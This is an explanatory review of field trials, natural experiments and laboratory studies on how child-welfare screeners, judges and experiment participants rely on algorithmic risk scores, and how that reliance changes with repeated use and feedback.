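The researchers registered the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them. Most other methods they tried gave similar results. The weakest result came from a simple count of visits, which fell by 13 percent, a difference large enough to arise by chance only one time in ten. Much of the effect may come from very few children. Showing teams the score cut the share of children in the worst 1 percent of the harm index from about 1.5 percent to 0.6 percent, or roughly 20 fewer children. If those 20 would otherwise have been six standard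 deviations above the average, they alone would account for nearly all the improvement.

Removals and repeat referrals did not change detectably. The trial had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15 percent change in removals, so an evaluation that relied on removals, the outcome the model predicts, would probably have found no effect even if there had been one of that size.

### How the teams could improve without following the score

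Suppose ten families score 17 and a team has time to investigate three. Without the score, the team spends much of its discussion piecing together old records. With the score, which sums up those records, it spends longer on the new call and chooses a different three, including a family where someone is hurting a child. The team makes better decisions with the score, but its rate of agreement with the score is the same because it investigates three of the ten either way.

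Several results fit this account. Among children whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, though this estimate is only borderline significant. If the teams were closing safer cases, they must have been investigating more dangerous ones. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries on 11 percent of the children they visited in the score group, compared with 6 percent in the group without scores.

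For these estimates to hold, though, investigations in the score group must have been much more effective. About 70 percent of children were not investigated. If those children were 0.06 standard deviations safer in the score group, the investigated 30 percent must have been at greater risk by about 0.14, because random assignment makes the two groups' total risk equal. Average harm across all children was nevertheless 0.05 lower in the score group, which is possible only if its investigated children also did slightly better than their counterparts. Each investigation in the score group would therefore have had to prevent about 0.17 standard deviations more harm than one in the other group. By comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had a harm index only 0.46 higher than the rest. An investigation that stops serious abuse could have that large a benefit, but the estimates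 are imprecise enough that the true figure may be much smaller.

When teams closed referrals that scored 20, the top of the scale, the children's later harm averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the norm if the team had not seen the score and 0.1 above if it had. The difference could be chance (p = 0.07), but it suggests that teams chose well when to override the score. Grimon and Mills conclude that a rule forcing investigation of high scores would have added little.

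The teams' notes may help explain this. When the score was available, 63 percent of notes mentioned siblings or custody, compared with 59 percent when it was not, and 69 percent used words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", compared with 65 percent. The reduction in harm was concentrated in complicated referrals, including those where the notes contained question marks or words such as "unclear". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score reduced the work of summarizing history, so teams could give more attention to the rest of the case. They cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that seeing any number at all reminded teams to think about the family's past.

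Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Teams with access to the score did about as well as this policy would have, or better, even under assumptions that favored the policy. But the comparison is imprecise, and the law would not have allowed the policy.

### Investigations of Black children

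Only 170 of the children were Black. When teams couldn't see the score, they were about 20 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. Among children with below-median scores, this gap was 43 points in the main regression, and it nearly disappeared when teams could see the score. Among children with higher scores, the gap was about 11 points whether or not teams could see the score.

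This striking result comes from a very small group, with as few as 23 children in some cells of the comparison. The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers define race and risk. When they added hospital records of race to the agency's, the estimated reduction among low-scoring children fell from 40 points to 22 and was no longer statistically significant. The analysis they had registered in advance uses the full 1-to-20 scale instead of splitting children at the median, and its result was not significant either. For Black children as a whole, the gap narrowed by 13 points, with a standard error of 11.

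The direction of the effect at least makes sense, because a low score indicates that a family has little worrying history, which could correct an exaggerated first impression. The before-and-after comparison in Allegheny County found an effect in the same direction, although the largest reduction there was at the highest scores.

### Inconsistent and corrected estimates

Grimon and Mills's January 2025 paper puts the fall in child injuries at 29 percent in the abstract and introduction, but at 21 percent in the results and conclusion. They do not explain the difference. The 29 percent may be left over from an earlier draft and cover only children referred in the trial's first year. It appears alongside a drop of 0.06 in the harm index, which matches the estimate for those children. It also implies about 21 injury visits per 100 children without the score, compared with 17 in the full sample,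 as one would expect if the researchers had followed the first-year children for longer. Grimon and Mills say they report the full sample throughout because they had not registered the first-year group in advance. If the 29 percent is left over from a draft, the 21 percent figure is more trustworthy, although it includes children whom the researchers could follow for only a few months.

The researchers explain two corrections to earlier drafts. One draft reported that access to the score made teams slightly less likely to investigate as scores rose, as if they were rejecting the tool's advice. The pattern came from 544 children whose referrals had gone to an overflow group that did not open the tool, and it disappeared once the researchers excluded them. They also withdrew a highly statistically significant result on disparities in harm between groups of children, after finding that a statistical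 command had mishandled the calculation. The estimates still point to smaller disparities, but the reduction could be due to chance.

The first correction matters most here. The people who made these decisions had not seen the score, so their decisions are not evidence that workers learn to resist it, although a reader of the earlier draft could have taken them that way.

### Why random access does not isolate repetition

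The software randomly assigned households, rather than workers, to have a score shown. In any given month, the same workers decided referrals with and without a score, so the difference between the two groups of referrals measures how seeing a score affected their decisions at that stage. All the workers were gaining practice with the tool, so no group remained new to it for comparison.

A researcher could compare the score's effect in the first months with its effect in the last. That would show whether the effect had changed, but not whether repetition was the cause, because staff, families and pandemic conditions also changed. Even a clear decline would be ambiguous, as these invented agreement rates show. They assume that the researcher knows the scores that were hidden from teams without access.

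| Invented agreement with the score | Score visible | Score hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First months | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
| Last months, if workers have stopped heeding the score | 57% | 55% | 2 points |
| Last months, if workers have begun to judge every family more as the model does | 65% | 63% | 2 points |

The effect of the score shrinks from 10 points to 2 in both of the later rows. In one row, workers have learned to ignore the score. In the other, they have learned so much from it that they barely need to see it, and they apply what they learned to families without a score. The middle columns distinguish these cases only if nothing else has changed how workers judge families without a score.

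A county could isolate the effect of repetition by giving the score to half its workers immediately and to the rest six months later, then comparing the two groups on similar referrals in the same week. In this county, the two groups would also have had to work in separate teams, because a worker new to the score who decides alongside five experienced users benefits from their experience.

### What the trial reveals about early and late cases

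Grimon and Mills looked for signs of learning in the children's outcomes, not in how closely teams followed the score. They divided the children into four equal groups by the date of their first referral. The reduction in harm was similar in the first three groups and absent in the last. This is probably because the researchers had only a short time to observe hospital visits for the last group, and every family reported after the trial could have a score anyway.

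The researchers describe the steady effect across the first three groups as consistent with a lack of learning, but warn that the margins of error are wide and that families with frequent referrals tended to appear early. The ambiguity in the table applies here too. If workers became better at using scores and applied some of what they learned to families without a score, both groups of children would benefit, and the difference between them could stay the same. Workers told the researchers that they had not consciously changed their approach to families without a score, but an interview would not reveal unconscious change.

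A separate test checked whether showing scores for some families affected how teams handled others on the same day. When a larger share of the other families had scores, teams did not investigate a given family significantly more or less often or spend a different amount of time on it, and its outcomes were no worse. This is some evidence that families with scores did not take attention away from the others. The test cannot detect lessons that build up over months, because workers apply what they have learned at every meeting, however many of that day's families have scores.

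The paper does not test whether results differed by worker experience or by the number of scored cases a worker had handled. The researchers had no demographic data on the workers, but they knew the size of each day's team. If the attendance records used for those figures identify individuals, researchers could count how many scores each person had seen before a given meeting. Based on the number of referrals in the trial, and with six people on a team, each worker would have seen between 50 and 130 scores over 17 months, far fewer than an Allegheny screener sees in one year.

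Random assignment would help only a little with such a count. Two workers who had each discussed 100 referrals would have seen about 50 scores apiece, though chance would typically shift each total by about five. A difference of five or ten scores is probably too small to change anyone's habits measurably. Larger differences would come mainly from some workers attending more meetings, and those workers may differ in other ways.

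The researchers could still use the data for a simpler analysis. For each quarter of the trial, they could plot the share of children investigated at each score, separately for families with visible and hidden scores. This would show whether the flat pattern for the whole trial hides an early period when teams followed the score and a later one when they departed from it. The only published evidence on how workers' attitudes developed is informal. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly remembered that the score summarized history and did not measure every kind of future risk. Grimon and Mills take this as a sign that the teams had not come to depend on it too heavily.

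### The Douglas County trial

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran a separate trial with Douglas County, Colorado, which had its own tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide. The tool's developers trained it on records from the Denver area, excluding Douglas County itself, whereas the model in Grimon and Mills's trial used data from the whole state. A score of 20 also corresponded to different risks, a 35 percent chance of removal in Douglas County and a 48 percent chance in Grimon and Mills's trial.

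Douglas County also randomized differently, with chance determining each day whether a team could see scores. Screeners might therefore see a family's score on the first report but not on the second. This design works well for measuring the effect on a single decision, but less well for following children over time, because a family reported four times would have only a 1 in 16 chance of never having its score seen, assuming even odds each time. Grimon and Mills assigned whole households to avoid this problem.

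The published accounts describe the effects on decisions as small. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, which studies transcripts from the same trial, Fitzpatrick and her co-authors call the tool's impact in the wider trial "unexpectedly modest". They suggest that teams' habit of discounting scores they disagreed with or found uninformative limits how much any such tool can change decisions. The transcripts date from soon after the tool was introduced, so if this explanation is right, teams did not need long practice with the tool to develop the habit.

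Grimon and Mills's teams did not investigate more children or favor those with high scores either, so their results are compatible with a small effect on decisions. The Douglas County teams might also have chosen different children with the same scores, but testing that would require data on an outcome such as hospital visits.

### A county where only the morning teams had scores

The most direct published claim that a score's influence fades comes from a study without random assignment, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026). The study examined a large county in the western United States that introduced a removal score in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, the software could display scores in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. The same pool of staff signed up for both, typically several times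 a month, and the data run to September 2023.

The researchers report that access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals but not higher-risk ones, and shifted some investigated families to a less intrusive track. These effects faded over time, so the score appears to have influenced staff decisions less even though teams' recorded use of the tool rose. That rise was contrary to what the researchers had gathered from talking to screeners.

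The evidence for this is thin. Haim and Vaithianathan publish a graph of rising use but no table of effects by period. The comparison of mornings with afternoons is also weak. After the tool was introduced, morning teams screened in 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, but the researchers couldn't check whether the gap had existed before because the timestamps were unreliable. After full adjustment, they estimate that access lowered the chance of investigation by 3.7 percentage points for the lowest-risk referrals, with a standard error of 2.3.

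They offer two readings of the fading effect, "desertion or internalization", which correspond to the two later rows of the invented table. Staff may have opened the score out of routine and disregarded it, or they may have learned from it and applied what they learned in the afternoons too. They also raise the possibility that the score's predictions became less accurate, since reporting patterns changed after the pandemic. Internalization is hard to reconcile with their defense of the comparison between sessions, which is that screeners were unlikely to learn much from "sparse interaction with the tool" in so short a time. If screeners learned little, internalization cannot explain much of the fading, but if they learned more, the afternoon sessions were not a clean comparison.

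Haim and Vaithianathan leave the effect of screeners' experience to future work, but their data are better suited to studying it than the data from either trial. For many meetings, the records identify the supervisor in charge by an anonymous code, and they include the score the model would have given each afternoon referral. A researcher could count how many scores each supervisor had seen and compare that supervisor's later afternoon decisions with the hidden scores. If supervisors internalize the score, those decisions should move closer to the hidden scores as the count rises. Desertion should change only their morning decisions.

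## How feedback and repeated cases change reliance in experiments with other risk tools

The field trials could not isolate the effect of repetition because all the workers were gaining practice at the same time. In a laboratory, researchers can give everyone the same number of cases and choose what feedback they get after each one. Several research groups have done this with other risk tools, most of which predict whether a defendant will break the law again. Most participants were members of the public or students, and they judged dozens of cases, whereas a screener judges hundreds. The results are therefore better evidence of what people learn quickly than of the effect of years of work.

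### What a series of cases can teach

The simplest thing people can learn from repeated cases is that the model makes mistakes. To learn this, they need to find out the outcomes or see advice that is plainly wrong even without knowing the outcome. Someone who hears that a high-scoring defendant stayed out of trouble may trust the next score less. Agreement with the model should then fall in every kind of case, including those where the model is right.

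People tend to overreact to an algorithm's mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this reaction "algorithm aversion" in 2015. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) summarises it as being less tolerant of an algorithm's errors than of other people's. Even a useful model is likely to make a mistake early on. If it is right in 68 percent of cases, it has an 85 percent chance of making at least one mistake in the first five. Even after 50 cases, the observed success rate will typically be six or seven percentage points from the true rate, so a user could not reliably distinguish this model from one that is right 60 percent of the time.

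Screeners benefit more from learning which kinds of case the model gets wrong. They should then agree with it less often in those cases and as often or more often in the others, so the overall agreement rate could rise or fall. Learning this from outcomes is slow. If one referral in 20 concerns a family new to the county, a screener would need about 200 outcomes to see ten such families. Screeners who know what information the model lacks can learn this faster, without waiting for outcomes.

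People can also get better at the task and need the score less, but they won't necessarily agree with it less. If they learn from the scores, their own judgments move closer to the model's scores, even when they can't see them. Learning from outcomes could raise or lower agreement, depending on how good the model is and what else people know.

### Prompt outcomes in the laboratory and missing ones at the hotline

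Experimenters can reveal an outcome seconds after a decision because they use old cases whose outcomes are already known. The AFST predicts what will happen within two years of a referral. An Allegheny screener would handle about a thousand more GPS referrals in that time, and even then would rarely learn the outcome of the first one.

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) point out in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* that judges occasionally learn, though never immediately, whether a bail decision was right, especially if the same defendant comes back to the same court.

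Laboratory feedback is also more complete than feedback on the job. Green and Chen used only defendants whom courts had released, so they knew in every case whether the defendant had broken the terms of release. A judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done, just as a screener never learns what an investigator would have found in a home that nobody visited.

For most referrals, the score is the only feedback screeners get quickly. Experiments in which people learn from scores without being told outcomes are therefore closer to a screener's situation than experiments that reveal the outcome after every case.

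### Twenty-five defendants and no outcomes

In June 2018 Green and Chen tested 554 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated, in steps of ten percentage points, the chance that each defendant would miss a court date or face a new arrest before trial. For 304 participants, the profiles included an estimate from a risk model that the researchers had built to resemble those used in American courts. The researchers did not tell participants what the defendants had gone on to do.

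Participants who saw the model's estimates matched them exactly 41 percent of the time. They predicted better than people without the model, but worse than the model alone. Among those who described their strategy, the few who had followed the model completely did best and the few who had ignored it did worst. Participants could generally tell how heavily they had relied on the model, but not how well they or the model had done. More confident participants did slightly worse, and participants' ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual performance on their 25 cases.

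Green and Chen included each case's position in the series when they analysed participants' deviation from the model, but they report no effect of position. Even a clear finding of no effect would not have shown that agreement stayed the same, because their measure counted estimates above the model's as positive and estimates below it as negative, so the two could cancel out. Someone who matched the model at first, then went 20 points above it for half the defendants and 20 below it for the rest, would average zero deviation throughout. The task took 20 minutes on average, which Green and Chen say was too short to capture how people's relationship with a risk tool develops.

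### Forty cases with immediate outcomes

Green and Chen ran a larger experiment in March 2019, which they describe in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They had 1,156 people judge defendants and 732 judge loan applicants, with 40 cases each. They randomly assigned participants to see no estimate from the model, to see its estimate, or to see its estimate and then learn the true outcome after each answer. Another group gave an estimate unaided, then saw the model's and could revise their own.

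The researchers scored each estimate as one minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which they coded as 0 or 1. A perfect estimate scored 1, and an estimate of 50 percent scored 0.75 whatever the outcome.

| Average score | Defendants | Loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People with the model's estimate and the outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
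| People with the model's estimate only | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who answered first, before seeing the estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| The same people's revised answers | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Learning the outcomes made people's estimates worse. With defendants, it removed almost all the benefit of having the model. On the first case, 42.9 percent of participants in this group gave exactly the model's estimate. Over the next 39 cases, the share averaged 26.4 percent and never rose above 31.4 percent.

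The clearest effect of case order in the recidivism experiments was a sudden drop in reliance after one case, not a gradual loss of trust. The drop had little to do with whether the model had done badly. Green and Chen found that answers moved toward the extremes, with estimates of 0 percent becoming 1.8 times as common for defendants and 2.8 times as common for loans. The outcome was always yes or no, and many participants apparently began to answer as if their estimates had to be as well.

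The feedback may even have seemed to reward them for it. Suppose that 30 percent of a group of defendants break the terms of release. Always answering 0 percent would earn a lower average score than always answering 30 percent (0.70 compared with 0.79). But it would look better case by case, because it would earn a perfect score seven times in ten, while always answering 30 percent would never earn one.

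This particular mistake could not occur at a hotline, because a screener's decision is already yes or no, but a related one could. If a court removes a child whose referral scored 3, the score looks badly wrong, even though about one in a hundred screened-in children in the lowest-risk group entered care under the AFST's first version. Staff who were told about individual removals without the overall removal rates might learn to distrust low scores for no good reason.

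Seeing outcomes also didn't help participants learn when to trust the model. With loans, they gave its better estimates no more weight than its worse ones, and with defendants they gave the better estimates slightly less. But they had little chance to do better, because the loan profiles contained exactly the facts the model used and the defendant profiles added only race and gender. Participants had no equivalent of the case narrative, which could have helped them see why an estimate was likely to be wrong.

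### Learning from the model's estimates

The people who answered before seeing the model's estimate learned something from it without being told any outcomes. Their unaided first answers were better than those of people who never saw the model, although both groups had the same information about each case. These first answers improved over the 40 cases when people assessed defendants, and sharply after the first case when they assessed loans. Only one other group across the two settings improved significantly over time.

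About 70 percent of the gain over people without the model was already present in participants' first answers, before they saw the model's estimate for that case. This looks like a small-scale version of the "internalization" that might explain the fading effect in the western county.

However, the improvement may have come entirely from learning how rare violations and defaults were. Someone who answered 30 percent every time without reading a profile would have averaged about 0.78 for the defendants and 0.81 for the loans, slightly better than the first answers in the table. The sudden jump with loans is consistent with this, since someone who had assumed that half of borrowers default could correct that after seeing a single estimate of 20 or 30 percent. New screeners could learn the same sort of thing from the AFST, but it would not help them tell one family from another.

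Learning of this kind can also make reliance look different depending on the measure. Suppose that early in a session a participant guesses 60 percent, sees the model's estimate of 30 and settles on 45. Later, the same participant guesses 40, sees an estimate of 30 and settles on 35. The participant moved halfway toward the estimate both times, so the weight given to it did not change. But the gap between the final answer and the estimate fell from 15 points to 5, as did the amount the participant's answer changed after seeing the estimate. A researcher could correctly report that agreement had risen, that the estimate's effect had shrunk, or that reliance was constant.

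### Fifty defendants and a good or bad start

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked members of the public for yes-or-no predictions, which are closer to a screening decision. Participants judged 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida. In the first of three studies, they predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, saw a computer's prediction, and answered again. The advice had a small effect, mainly shifting answers toward no new crime.

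In the second study, participants learned after each case whether the defendant had reoffended. This feedback did not make them more likely to follow the computer's advice, though following it would have been sensible. The published description of the 50 cases implies that the computer was right about 38 of them. It predicted that 18 defendants would reoffend, but 24 did. Three-quarters of its 12 mistakes were missed reoffenders, so it missed nine people who reoffended and wrongly flagged three who did not.

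The researchers also varied the start of the series. A run of good advice at the beginning did not make people more likely to follow the model, and it made no difference whether the early advice mostly predicted new crimes or mostly predicted none. This counts against the simple idea that trust depends on the first few cases. The comparison is between groups with different feedback and different starts, so it does not show how agreement changed from the first case to the fiftieth.

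In the third study, paying people for correct answers did not make them more responsive to the advice, but paying them to follow it did. Hotline workers receive no such payment, but the extra paperwork for a formal override and the monthly discussions of override rates also encourage them to follow the score. If agreement rises with time at a hotline, these incentives could explain the increase, rather than anything staff have learned about the model.

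All these participants made predictions about strangers, with only a small bonus at stake. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) distinguishes crowd workers, who only predict, from experts, who decide, but still defends such experiments as a way to discover general features of how people use algorithms. It also describes earlier work on recidivism scores as mainly concerned with predictive performance and fairness, which helps explain why researchers have paid so little attention to case order.

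### Learning the model's mistakes

More recent experiments have tested what people retain after they stop using the tool. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) found that people can pick up a model's errors and keep making them without it, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion.

The researchers gave 86 medical students a fictitious disease to diagnose. Each tissue sample was a square of 2,500 dark and light cells, and the students had to say which colour was more common. After 12 practice cases, everyone classified 60 samples, half of the students with advice from a simulated AI and half without. The advice was right for 50 samples and wrong for all ten in which 40 percent of the cells were dark. The researchers placed none of those ten among the first ten cases, so that an early mistake would not discourage students from using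 the advice. Nobody received feedback. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without advice.

| Share of answers | Students who had AI advice | Students who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the 40-percent-dark samples, advice visible to the AI group | 35% | 1% |
| Wrong on the same kind of sample, with no advice | 26% | 1% |
| Evenly split samples placed in the category the AI had wrongly favoured | 76% | 39% |

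The students could have discovered the AI's weakness without feedback, because it always failed on the same kind of sample and the control group could classify such samples almost perfectly by eye. Many students still followed the AI, and they made the same error on evenly split samples, which it had never classified for them. Those who made more of these errors tended to rate the AI as more helpful and more accurate. The average of 35 percent could mean that about a third of the students followed the wrong advice every time or that most of them did so occasionally.

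Screeners could plausibly learn a similar error from the AFST. A screener who sees hundreds of low scores for families with few local records might come to regard newcomers as safe, and would have no simple visual check to correct that impression. The order of work gives some protection, since screeners normally review the allegations before they see the score, whereas Vicente and colleagues showed the advice together with the sample. Their task was also artificial, and their AI was wrong about one type of case every time, which is a much more extreme fault than a real risk model is likely to have.

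If some of this happens at a hotline, experienced workers may miss some of what the score misses, which is another reason to be cautious about using them as the standard for novices.

### Learning to diagnose cancer with an AI's help

In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with a harder task and a real model. At a Chinese teaching hospital, 576 medical novices each judged 30 chest scans, half of which showed a malignant growth. The AI was right about 25. Beforehand, everyone attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten other cases. Only some workshops used scans with the AI's markings and its estimate of the chance of cancer.

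Novices who trained with the AI's markings and then worked alone were right 71.0 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for novices who had no AI at either stage. The difference was larger when they also had the AI's help with the 30 scans. The table converts the published rates for those participants into numbers of scans.

| Average per 30 scans, with AI help available | Trained without AI | Trained with AI |
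|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 21.0 | 22.8 |
| Overrode it when it was right | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Overrode it when it was wrong | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Accuracy | 75.5% | 81.3% |

Training with the AI made novices agree with it more. Their accuracy improved entirely because they overrode the AI less often when it was right; they did not catch more of its mistakes. The share of their overrides that corrected an error rose from 37 to 46 percent, but they needed 50 percent to match the AI's accuracy of 83.3 percent.

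He and colleagues also report that AI training made novices more likely to reject wrong advice, but this result depends on the cut-off for counting the AI's estimate as a cancer diagnosis. In the table, the cut-off is a probability of 50 percent. The extra rejections appear only when the researchers raise it to 95 percent. Judging by the sample sizes in their tests, the AI then counts as wrong on 13 scans instead of 5. A novice who sees an 80 percent estimate and correctly diagnoses cancer would be recorded as rejecting wrong advice, even though the estimate favored cancer. The safer conclusion is that the novices learned when to accept good advice.

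In a second experiment, some novices had the AI's help for the first 15 of the 30 scans and then lost it. They judged 87.7 percent of the remaining 15 correctly, compared with 77.8 percent for novices who worked alone throughout. While they had the AI, they went against its advice 76 percent of the time when it was wrong and 14 percent when it was right. They may have learned which cases the AI tended to get wrong, but they could also see the whole scan, so they may simply have judged each one sensibly.

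Novices in another group saw only the growth's location and the AI's probability of cancer during the workshop, without the measurements shown in the first experiment. They later reached 82.4 percent unaided. People can therefore learn something from a bare number when they can compare it with the full case, which is roughly what a screener does with a score and a narrative.

Shared training had a drawback for groups. When the researchers combined the answers of novices who had trained with the AI but worked without it, majority votes among three people were right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with the 79.7 percent expected if their mistakes had been independent. This shortfall was slightly larger than among novices who had never seen the AI. Screening teams whose members have all learned from the same score may find that discussion catches fewer errors than they expect.

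These results probably differ from those of the tissue experiment partly because Vicente and colleagues designed their AI's mistakes to teach a false rule. The cancer novices also had a lecture, detailed markings to study and a prize for the most accurate. As He and colleagues stress, their participants still had to examine each scan, whereas in recent experiments students and programmers did worse on their own after a chatbot had given them complete solutions. On that view, screeners learn very little from a risk score unless they work through the referral instead of going straight to the number.

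### One score shown to lawyers and judges

Experiments with a single exposure are much easier to run, and one of them directly concerns child welfare. Trail (2024), in *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making*, surveyed about 250 American lawyers, judges and law students with experience in child welfare or juvenile law, but only ten of them were judges.

All participants read about Jonas, a ten-year-old whose mother may have been neglecting him, and answered as if they were the judge. They rated on a six-point scale how likely they were to put him in state custody, place him in a foster home or leave him with his mother. They then saw a randomly chosen risk score (low, medium or high) and a statement that the model was 90 percent accurate, and rated the options again. They repeated these steps for Carlos, a five-year-old.

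Because the scores were random, any difference between the groups' second answers must come from the score. County records can't be used to separate this influence from coincidental agreement. Seeing a high score rather than a low one moved answers on state custody toward removal by about 0.6 points for Jonas and 0.8 for Carlos. People's first answers were still by far the best predictor of their second answers, and their confidence in their decisions hardly changed.

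Trail raises the concern that even a medium score pushed people toward removal, but comparing it with a low score does not establish this. The medium score might have left opinions unchanged while the low score made people more willing to leave the child at home. Testing a group that answered twice without seeing any score would have shown whether the medium score itself had an effect.

The survey cannot show how the score's influence would change with use either, and Trail says the long-term effects are unknown. The score affected answers to the custody question somewhat more for Carlos, the second child, but everyone read the cases in the same order, so the increase could reflect a second exposure, Carlos's age or the other facts of his case. Participants also could not see the model fail, and they had been told to expect much better accuracy than any real child welfare model has achieved.

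Adding more cases would not solve the problem. Random scores work in a short experiment because participants have no reason yet to doubt them. By the fiftieth child, attentive participants would have noticed that alarming families often got low scores and stable ones got high scores, and they would reasonably stop relying on the scores. To study the effect of practice, researchers need a score that is informative about risk and a way to separate its influence from the judgments participants would have made without it.

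## How judges' use of risk scores changed over months and years

The laboratory experiments followed people for a few dozen cases, but some American courts have given risk scores to the same judges for years. Virginia introduced a score for sentencing statewide in 2002, and Kentucky required one in bail decisions from 2011. Researchers in both states found that judges changed their decisions when the score was introduced and that its influence later weakened. It is much less clear whether practice with the score caused that weakening.

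### Bail in Kentucky

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what terms. Often the judge sets money bail, and people who can't pay it stay in jail. Kentucky's 2011 law made release without money bail the default for defendants whom the risk tool rated low or moderate risk, though judges could overrule that default.

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). The rise was larger among low- and moderate-risk defendants. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that "judges were going back to their prior ways".

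The law had a much smaller effect on who got out of jail. In the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* (2018), Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 percent before the law to 67 percent after it. If judges had always followed the default, the rate would have risen by 37 points instead of 4. The median judge waived money bail for only 37 percent of these defendants, overruling the default about two-thirds of the time. Far more than 37 percent got out, so many must have paid bail. For defendants who could pay, a waiver saved money but didn't change whether they went home.

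In Kentucky, the risk score's influence clearly faded over more than four years, but it was small to begin with. Most judges were overruling the default often, so the decline looks more like the end of a partial experiment than a loss of trust.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's score applied to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who had no violent convictions and faced jail or prison under the state's sentencing guidelines. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points on a worksheet. If the total fell below a cut-off, the cover sheet recommended diversion, which meant probation, another alternative to incarceration, or a short jail term in place of prison.

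A judge might divert a low-scoring defendant without considering the score, just as Allegheny's screeners made decisions that agreed with the AFST's scores before they had them. To isolate the recommendation's effect, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. A point or two makes little difference to how dangerous someone is, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off probably comes from the recommendation. Defendants just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were roughly a fifth shorter.

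Judges followed the recommendation to divert in only 44 percent of cases. They also became stricter with defendants who were not recommended for diversion, so the overall incarceration rate stayed the same, and reconvictions did not fall. Judges appeared to use the score less over time, and Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that judges did not find it useful. In a later statewide survey they cite, only half the judges said they always or almost always considered the score. One judge, explaining the lack of interest to interviewers, compared using the score to going to a psychic.

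The judges had some reason for this. In their *Online Appendix* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac put the score's area under the curve, which measures how well it ranks people, at 58 percent, compared with 76 percent for the AFST. Their own model, which used more data and a more flexible method, reached only 59 percent. Reoffending is hard to predict within a group of similar defendants, so a better tool of the same kind would not have helped much.

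The bigger conflict was over age. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, more than the nine added for five or more earlier terms of adult incarceration. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency and continued to do so. The appendix compares defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, allowing for differences between judges. In the first two years of statewide use, those under 23 received sentences about 23 percent shorter than older defendants. Women's sentences were about 12 percent shorter than men's, and Black defendants' sentences were about 12 percent longer than other defendants'.

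In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret judges' departures from the risk scores as a sign that judges had objectives other than preventing crime. Such objectives can justify leniency toward a nineteen-year-old, but they are a poor justification for longer sentences for Black defendants. An override rate would count both kinds of departure equally.

The researchers also checked whether judges were correcting the score's mistakes. They built a second estimate of each defendant's risk from court records and found no relationship between it and judges' decisions to depart from the recommendation. But a judge who has heard from a defendant's employer or drug counselor may know something that is in neither the score nor the second estimate, much as a screener may know something from the case narrative.

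None of this explains the decline very well. Judges were lenient toward young defendants before the score existed and in its first two years. The conflict over age therefore helps explain why they seldom followed the score, but it could explain the decline only if they were slow to notice how heavily the score counted youth.

### Five possible causes of the fading

A statewide average can fall even if no judge has learned anything about the score. The main possible causes would look different in records that identify the judge.

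| Possible cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Judges learn where the score goes wrong | Departures increase in the kinds of cases that the score predicts badly, and not in others |
| Judges return to habit | Each judge drifts back toward the rate they had before the score, including in cases the score predicts well |
| Managers stop paying attention | Judges change in the same months, however many scores each has seen, and change back after a reminder |
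| Turnover | Individual judges stay the same, and the average moves when judges leave or arrive |
| The mix of cases changes | Decisions about similar defendants stay the same, and the average moves with the mix |

Judges sometimes see their mistakes when a defendant they released comes back to court, but they don't see when they have jailed someone needlessly. Suppose a judge releases 100 low-risk defendants and 10 of them get into trouble. The judge may hear about all 10. If the judge had jailed all 100, 90 people would have been locked up needlessly, and nobody could have said which 90. A judge who learns from the visible mistakes will become stricter, even if the tool correctly predicted that about one in ten would get into trouble.

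Something like this could have happened in Kentucky, where missed court dates and pretrial crime both rose after the law. Stevenson attributes the fading effect to habit, but judges' old habit was also stricter, so releases would fall whether judges were returning to habit or reacting to bad experiences. Comparing individual judges would help distinguish the two explanations. If courts assign cases more or less at random, luck partly determines whether a judge's first few releases under the new law include a serious failure. Unlucky judges should become strict sooner than lucky ones if bad experiences drive the change, but both groups should drift back at about the same speed if habit does.

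Weaker management attention could plausibly explain why judges use a score less over time, wherever a launch brings training and publicity that later stop. In 2009 Virginia made compliance with the sentencing guidelines a formal part of judges' reappointment reviews, but this change is a poor test of that explanation. A diversion recommendation only added to the sentences that counted as compliant, so a judge could ignore every such recommendation, sentence within the ordinary range and still have a perfect record. The reviews therefore gave judges no particular reason to return to the score. Sending a reminder to some courts several months before others would be a much better test.

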